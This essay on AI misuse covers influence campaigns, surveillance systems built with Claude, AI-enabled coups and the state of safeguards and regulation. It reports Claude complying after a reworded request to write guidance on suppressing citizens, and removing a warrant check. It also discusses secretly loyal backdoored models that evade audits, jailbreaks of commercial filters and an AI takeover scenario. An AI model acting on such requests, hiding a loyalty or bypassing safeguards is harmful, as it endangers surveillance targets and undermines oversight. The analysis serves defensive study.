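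Operations did better when they used an audience someone else had built. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to prepare material for a real FM radio station, which broadcast it daily. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives placed almost 100 invented stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude analyze about 8,400 of an activist's posts and then chat with his contacts in his name.

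In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) think AI could build its own audiences. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms. Such agents could spend months in separate online communities and then make the same opinion seem to arise independently in all of them. This might mislead people who judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it. A swarm could also harass critics until they withdrew from public life, or fill the web with false text that later AI models would train on.

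There are good reasons to doubt that AI swarms would work as well as Schroeder and colleagues fear. Swarms must compete with real people for attention to build a following, and coordination among thousands of accounts may make them detectable. Platforms also have a commercial reason to step in if bots drive users away. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this commercial incentive and describe the harms as conditional. The persuasion experiments reveal little about swarms because they tested one chatbot with one willing partner. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Badji and colleagues) reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were yet running large-scale influence campaigns.

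The US midterm elections in November 2026 provided more examples. On 20 October a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people saw the video within a day and that researchers linked it to a Russian group. The next morning Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users, probably because there were no reliable reports about it yet. The Council's piece came out the day before the vote, so it could not measure any effect on the result.

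American political advertisers can buy an audience. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. One showed a Democratic candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Foreign campaigns may also have faced less resistance than before. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that the federal government was cooperating less with states and companies.

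### Surveillance without watchers

Surveillance, unlike propaganda, does not have to persuade anyone. A shortage of staff used to limit it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people and still could not listen to every call. Computers have long been able to store everyone's messages, but AI can also read and translate them and guess what each writer believes.

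Anthropic found a Chinese intelligence operation that collected information on religious groups. A single office with an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The files had a section for anything officials could use as leverage.

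Other Chinese users worked for local police or state security. Claude refused a request from one of them, but after the user reworded it, Claude wrote guidance on suppressing ten private citizens, including through coercive interviews and close monitoring. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another user, who knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude helped pick out people who were short of money or separated from their families, and wrote to them in the local dialect.

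In Iran, a security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and chose 39 opposition accounts to watch. A related unit used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected people's identities from social networks.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude in place of engineers to build a national surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. The system can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a file on any phone number. The system runs on local computers with a different AI model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

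AI will make mistakes at this scale. Suppose 2,500 of the 25 million numbers belong to government opponents, and the software classifies 99% of numbers correctly. It would correctly flag 2,475 opponents' numbers and wrongly flag almost 250,000 others. Such a list would be of little use to police who need evidence for a court, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid might not mind the errors.

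AI still cannot make arrests, and Anthropic does not report any that resulted from these operations. Most of the governments involved were already persecuting the same groups. But AI lowers the cost of surveillance, which lets them watch ordinary people who would not have been worth an analyst's time. Members of a small church or student group may stop attending if they think the state might be reading every message. AI surveillance also involves fewer people who could leak a file or refuse an order.

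### Will people stop believing true evidence?

Schroeder and colleagues also worry that people who know how much could be fake may start to doubt real recordings. A politician caught taking a bribe on camera can then call the video AI-generated. Some propagandists may want to be exposed, because news of a fake also spreads doubt.

The experiments so far suggest that people are more prone to trust too much than too little. In the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of a persuader's claims were false. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as AI as when it claimed to be human. Neither study tested whether fakes make people reject the truth. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people a series of fakes, then showing everyone genuine recordings and comparing how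 many each group believed. Such a test might still miss an effect that builds up over years.

Checking whether media is real is not easy either. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a US legal institute, could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves.

People have raised similar alarms before. Four days before the British general election of 1924, the *Daily Mail* published a letter, almost certainly forged, in which a Soviet leader urged British communists to prepare for revolution. Labour lost power and many of its supporters blamed the letter, but the party gained about a million votes. The Conservatives won largely because the Liberal vote collapsed. In 1938, American newspapers reported a mass panic over a radio play about a Martian invasion, but later research found that far fewer listeners had panicked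 than the papers claimed.

Sometimes the fears were justified. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsis and broadcast the names of people to hunt down. It had a large audience with few other sources of news, and armed militias were ready to act. By that standard, AI-written propaganda on a popular radio station in the Central African Republic is more worrying than 70 fake news sites with almost no readers.

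Courts and newspapers have always checked who took a picture and whether anyone else saw the same thing, and they can keep doing so even when fakes are perfect. Well-known institutions may even benefit from such fakes, because people will want someone to vouch for what they see. But a villager who films soldiers burning houses, with no other witnesses, will find it harder to be believed.

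## Could a few people use AI to seize power?

A ruler who wants to take or keep power unlawfully needs soldiers who obey, police who make arrests and officials who keep working, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. The people they worry about, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies, already have lawful access to AI, so security against theft would not stop them.

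Davidson and colleagues' argument covers soldiers who overthrow a government and elected leaders who override the legal limits on their office, as Peru's president Alberto Fujimori did in 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's support. The AI they have in mind outperforms people at most of the work that governments, armies and AI companies do. Today's systems outperform people at some programming and mathematics, but not at soldiering.

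### Three ways to do without people

A government might replace staff with AI for ordinary reasons, such as to save money or to keep up with rival armies doing the same. If one leader controls the AI's instructions, each replacement also removes someone who could have refused an order. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if five people obey it, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The order then has about a 33% chance of success. If obedient AI replaces three of the five, the chance rises to 64%.

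Someone in charge of an AI company could build a model that is secretly loyal to them. Customers and inspectors would see a normal assistant. The army and civil service would adopt it because it was capable, and it would serve them well until the person it was loyal to needed its help. Unlike most backdoors planted by data poisoning, this loyalty would have no fixed trigger, so the model would have to work out when and how to help. If it also helped to train later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

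A small group could also keep the strongest system to itself, perhaps at first for a good reason such as preventing theft. The group could use thousands of copies for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapon design while everyone else used older models. If the system also sped up AI research, the group's lead would grow without outsiders noticing. Eventually the group might be able to take over the state's forces or build its own, though it would face the same delays in making weapons as a country with a stolen model.

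These routes can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it to build a hidden loyalty into the version the army buys.

### Did refusal stop past coups?

Recent events in South Korea are good evidence that refusal matters. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got past them and voted 190 to 0 to end it, less than three hours after his announcement. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which obedient robots would not have done.

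But one refusal may not be enough. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government found other commanders, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is harder to interpret. A committee of eight, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance. Crowds surrounded the building to protect it, the troops never stormed it, and the coup collapsed after three days. The plotters had wanted to hold the Soviet Union together, but according to *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics*, their failure led directly to its break-up in December.

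Sebestyen (2026), in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet coup was certain to fail once the army refused to fire on protesters. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, puts more weight on what officers expected each other to do. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Attempts led by senior officers tend to do better, but the Soviet one failed although all the high-level officers supported it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

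Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. No officer wants to be on the losing side, so each tries to back whoever the others will back. According to Australian Outlook, plotters win by making success look inevitable, even if they have to bluff about how much of the army has joined them. The Soviet plotters bluffed badly. They left Yeltsin free, their spokesman's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the state evening news showed Yeltsin on the tank.

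Ghana, Singh's main case, had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981, according to Lawfare. On 4 June 1979, junior soldiers freed Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer on trial for a failed mutiny three weeks earlier. They had almost no senior support, but they captured the radio station, and Rawlings called on other soldiers to join them. The army commander led a counter-attack and died in the fighting, and the military government soon fell. Many soldiers resented their generals' corruption and refused to fight for them, which in this case helped the coup.

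A simple calculation shows how conscience and expectations work together. Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding. Being on the losing side would cost the officer L, and joining the coup has a cost to conscience, c, whoever wins. Joining then costs (1 − p) × L + c on average, and opposing costs p × L. The officer joins if:

p > ½ + c ÷ (2 × L)

| Cost to conscience, compared with the cost of losing (invented) | The officer joins if the chance of success is above |
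|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 40% as large | 70% |
| 80% as large | 90% |
| As large or larger | Never |

A good bluff raises p, while an order to shoot a crowd raises c. In Moscow, the plotters appeared to be losing and needed their troops to do something terrible. The troops' refusal probably decided the outcome at the parliament building, but it is easier to refuse people who seem about to lose. In Ghana, the broadcast and the other soldiers' response to it seem to have mattered more than anyone's moral objections to using force.

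History therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. Rulers do need people, but people often help whoever they expect to win, so they are a less dependable barrier to seizing power than Davidson and colleagues suggest. AI could still make a large difference, because an obedient machine has no conscience and no fear of backing the losing side. Plotters would not need to convince it that they will win. Groups that few officers would follow today might gain the most.

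### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that AI cannot run a country yet. People still repair vehicles, guard bases and keep the electricity on, including for data centres. In March 1920, right-wing troops took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but civil servants would not cooperate, workers went on strike, and the new government lasted about four days.

However, The Strategy Bridge notes that plotters usually win with relatively little force. They might need AI to replace only a few units in the capital. Dependence on human labour therefore protects better against a long dictatorship than against the coup itself. This protection will also weaken as AI and robots take over more jobs.

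Plotters would also face rivals with their own AI, such as regional governments, other AI companies and foreign states, so exclusive access is dangerous mainly when the lead is large. A company a few months ahead of its competitors might not be able to overcome everyone else, unless its AI was rapidly extending that lead.

Courts can rule a seizure of power unlawful, but they rely on officials to carry out the ruling, as officials did in South Korea. If AI systems that obeyed the ruler replaced those officials, a judge might have nobody left to enforce an order.

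A plan to build a secretly loyal model would be hard to hide if many engineers had to help. Suppose 20 people know about it and each has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it that year is about 64%, but it would be about 14% if AI did most of the technical work and only three people knew. A ruler who openly replaces officials with obedient AI, by contrast, may have little to hide until giving it an unlawful order.

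Anyone who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it. A commenter on the summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a human coup would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to seize power, because the plotters could not easily use people to keep control of it. That risk might make careful plotters hesitate, but reckless ones would expose everyone to both a human coup and an AI takeover.

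### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

There appears to be no publicly known case of a developer building a secretly loyal model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made small experimental ones to see whether auditors could catch them. The three main models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. If a user had extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the model usually encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

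Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal its loyalty through its answers alone:

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activated this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it served | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models did not do much better. Auditors cannot test every possible beneficiary in every relevant situation, because nobody can list all those situations in advance. A large developer could perhaps afford the testing itself. With 500 people, 1,000 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, it would take 10 million conversations.

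False alarms are also a problem. When the automated auditor was told both the politician and the circumstances, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from an unmodified copy of the smallest model in 70% of conversations, possibly because small models go along with extreme requests.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random training conversations looked. When one conversation in eight had been tampered with, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were tampered ones. When one in 32 had been tampered with, three got the highest rating, and one of those was a tampered one. The first sample would have contained about 12 tampered conversations, so many got lower ratings, but finding a single tampered conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

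These numbers are small and come from small models, and a well-resourced insider could probably hide the tampering better, as Draganov and colleagues did. Data checks also require someone who has access to the data and does not answer to the person under suspicion. Methods that look inside a model may be more promising, as Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden aim suggested, but Lamerton and Roger did not test them.

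### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic each accused the other of wanting too much control over military AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

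Anthropic feared that the government might misuse AI. Amodei told officials that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In his January essay, he had called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". His objection to autonomous weapons in the negotiations was about reliability, but a ban would also keep human soldiers, who can refuse orders, in their role.

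The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might misuse Claude. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. One of his under secretaries warned in a memo that Claude would be a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. This resembles the hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe, with Anthropic as the plotter.

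On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Days earlier, he had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Both sides had some reason to worry. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests or technically enforce its two bans, so the bans depended on the government's good faith. Elected officials can reasonably object when a private company restricts the armed forces more than the law does. One company's refusal may also achieve as little as one general's. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

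On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic's lack of access largely rules out its switching Claude off in the middle of a war, but it doesn't rule out a loyalty trained into a model before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model by examining its answers, and Lamerton and Roger found that such tests can miss a narrow loyalty, which is a reason to inspect every supplier's models more closely, not just Anthropic's.

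The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September, it ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

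The case is mixed evidence that courts would stop a government from misusing AI. A judge ruled against the president, but in April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A government that planned to misuse AI could cite national security in the same way.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights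 Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

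## How well do the defences work?

Someone who misuses a commercial model has to get past its refusals and filters, and sometimes an identity check, and then avoid detection by the company. Someone with a stolen or open-weight model faces only barriers outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders.

### Refusals and filters

Trained refusals often fail, as the tests described earlier showed, so developers back them up with classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and can block an answer. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that guard against its use in hacking. According to SC Media, one looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and another makes the final decision on anything the first flags. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When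 these block a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it.

Deciding which requests to block is hard because many have both good and bad uses. Anthropic wants to block ransomware and allow debugging, but a security firm that breaks into a client's network to test it uses much the same methods as a criminal. Fable's classifiers block this kind of work too, because they cannot detect who has permission. As a safety margin, they also block many requests that are probably harmless.

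At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says the new version's hacking safeguards intervene about 60% less often. This is partly because Anthropic now lets Fable look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. The biology classifiers now block 85% fewer harmless questions about basic biology and medicine.

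The filters did well in tests before release. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, trying 30 publicly known bypass techniques across some of them, and the model complied with none. Outsiders also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

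The institute's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, according to its first general report on AI. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That much expert work would deter most casual users, but not a state or a well-funded gang.

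A filter's effectiveness also depends on how many times someone can try to get past it. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A person who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%, provided the person cannot open another account.

### A bypass that took a model offline

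Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

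Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, US government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

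The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale based on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By this measure, a restriction becomes less valuable as other tools gain the same abilities. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

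### Identity checks and restricted access

Companies can allow more borderline work if they know who is asking. Anthropic therefore offers the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong filters, while Claude Mythos has fewer filters and is only for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate programmes, and life scientists get relaxed filters only for their own field. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the same arrangement applies to the version released in November 2026.

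OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, now called Daybreak Access and divided into two tiers, Blue and Red. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Individuals have to pass a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a passkey stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes a stolen password much less useful.

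No public figure appears to exist for how many malicious applicants these checks have turned away. The checks can fail, since an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day of its limited release. An ID check also can't show what somebody intends. Most of the biologists whose accounts Anthropic closed were real scientists, and some might have passed a check of their qualifications.

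Restricted access also excludes some people who would put a model to good use. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, so a hospital in Kenya could not use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Fable's restrictions who thinks concentrating such abilities slows science and is "net negative for humanity". And governments may want a say in who gets access. During the dispute over Fable, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

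### Account monitoring and threat reports

A filter has to decide within seconds, but investigators can look back over weeks of activity and connect requests that seemed harmless on their own. To make this possible, Anthropic by default keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. It is now introducing an alternative for business customers that keeps the records on the customer's own systems. Automated checks still run there, but by default the customer carries out any human review. This is better for privacy, but it relies on the customer's reviewers being honest and alert.

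Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese officials who were monitoring critics. In one case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard blocked it. Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the developer continued the work in smaller pieces. Closing accounts ended some operations, but Mali's surveillance system was already running without Claude, and the operator of the biologists' platform returned within days.

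Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September account involved Fable or Mythos. Good safeguards could explain this, and they seem to be why Zhipu gave up on harvesting Fable's hacking skills.

Limited access could also explain it. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos, and Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months the account covers. Many attackers could also get what they needed from cheaper Claude models. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, especially by patient state hackers. If three groups had misused Fable and Anthropic had an even chance of catching each one, it would still have had a one in eight chance of missing all three.

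To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many attempts the filters blocked and how often the monitoring team caught simulated attacks it had not been warned about. Without those figures, the lack of known misuse is encouraging but does not show that the safeguards work.

Threat reports help other companies recognise the same attackers, who often use several models. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security. They meant sharing through trusted systems that connect AI companies, other industries and government. Published reports are slower and less complete than such systems, because the company chooses which cases to include and its attackers can read the reports too.

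### DNA orders, software repairs and chips

Biologists commonly order custom DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether or not the customer used AI, and whichever model they used. But it has been largely voluntary. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them parts of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved test. A 2024 US policy was meant to make federally funded scientists buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025.

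Screening also has to keep up with AI protein design. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested screening programs on computer-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The programs missed many variants at first, but after their makers updated them, they caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is uncertain how dangerous the remaining 3% are, but the study shows that developers can fix screening programs much as they fix other software.

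Efforts to repair software are advancing faster. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives Mythos to organisations that defend or maintain important software. The company announced about 150 more members in June. An executive order signed that month set up a US government clearing house for reports of software flaws. But Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost and a lack of capable staff can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes.

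The newest barrier restricts remote access to computing power. Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

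Smuggling may weaken the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The rule also slows the training of new models more than it limits the use of finished ones. A criminal group that rents a few chips to run an open-weight model is far too small a customer for the rule to affect.

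### What companies have promised

Many AI companies describe their safeguards, and the conditions under which they would add more, in published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

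Many companies say they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Some measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any single company appearing reckless. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

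Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The low scores therefore do not mean that the companies' safeguards stop only a fifth of attacks. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades to develop their practices. The scores are better evidence that most companies have made promises too vague for outsiders to hold them to.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

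The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to send its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Developers of open-weight models must also follow the rules on serious risks.

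In July 2026 Anthropic signed a separate European code on fake content, and it now adds an invisible statistical watermark to text from its newer models. Regulators, news organisations and some others can check for the watermark with a detector. This could help identify propaganda written with Claude, but not text from models that don't add a watermark.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

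Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. It had three major proposals before it as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to third parties, a measure aimed more at accidents than at misuse.

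Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill of its own. It would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said it would rewrite that part.

### Restrict the abilities or strengthen society?

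Some people want to keep dangerous abilities away from most users through filters, vetting and limits on releasing weights. Others expect such restrictions to fail and want to prepare society for that. The best-known case for the second view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a polite email to a company's accountant looks the same from a colleague as from a fraudster, but an email provider can check where the message came from and what is attached.

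Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction becomes harder to enforce as more people can afford to build capable models. They add that it concentrates AI in a few companies, which creates single points of failure and gives everyone else less practice in defending themselves. Rescorla thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because they can turn to open models, and concludes that governments should focus on limiting the consequences.

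The Amazon bypass is good evidence for this view. The government took Fable away from every customer for more than two weeks over abilities that weaker models already had. The responders at Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model because commercial safeguards blocked their investigation. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so even a perfect filter on a closed model gives only temporary protection.

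The case for restriction is strongest in biology. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for immune systems, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Filters can also be effective, as when they limited the bird-flu researcher to weaker Claude models. Ordinary customers lose less when a developer withholds dangerous biology than when it withholds hacking skills.

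Restricting an AI ability makes the most sense when few developers have it, open models are unlikely to match it soon, one misuse could be catastrophic and defences take a long time to build. Stronger defences are the better investment when open models already have the ability, defenders can use it too and victims can recover. Phishing is a good example of a threat that calls for stronger defences, while restriction suits advanced biology unless open models are about to catch up. For finding software flaws, restriction makes more sense at first, but the case shifts towards stronger defences as more models learn to do it.

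The two approaches can also support each other, because restriction gives defenders time. Suppose a closed model can find a new class of software flaws, and defenders with early access repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows how many they would have repaired by the time an open model could find the same flaws, using invented rates:

| Time until an open model catches up | Repaired at 5% a month | Repaired at 20% a month |
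|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 49% |
| 6 months | 26% | 74% |
| 12 months | 46% | 93% |

Three months of fast repair achieves slightly more than a year of slow repair does. A restriction that keeps out most defenders as well as attackers could therefore do more harm than good, even if it lasts longer.

The two sides cannot avoid disagreeing about open weights, because a government cannot both publish a model and withhold it. Rescorla wants trusted developers to keep producing open-weight models, partly so that people who need one do not have to rely on a developer they distrust. Restricting access also does nothing to prevent the seizures of power that Davidson and colleagues fear, because the plotters could probably use the strongest model and might be able to order its filters removed.
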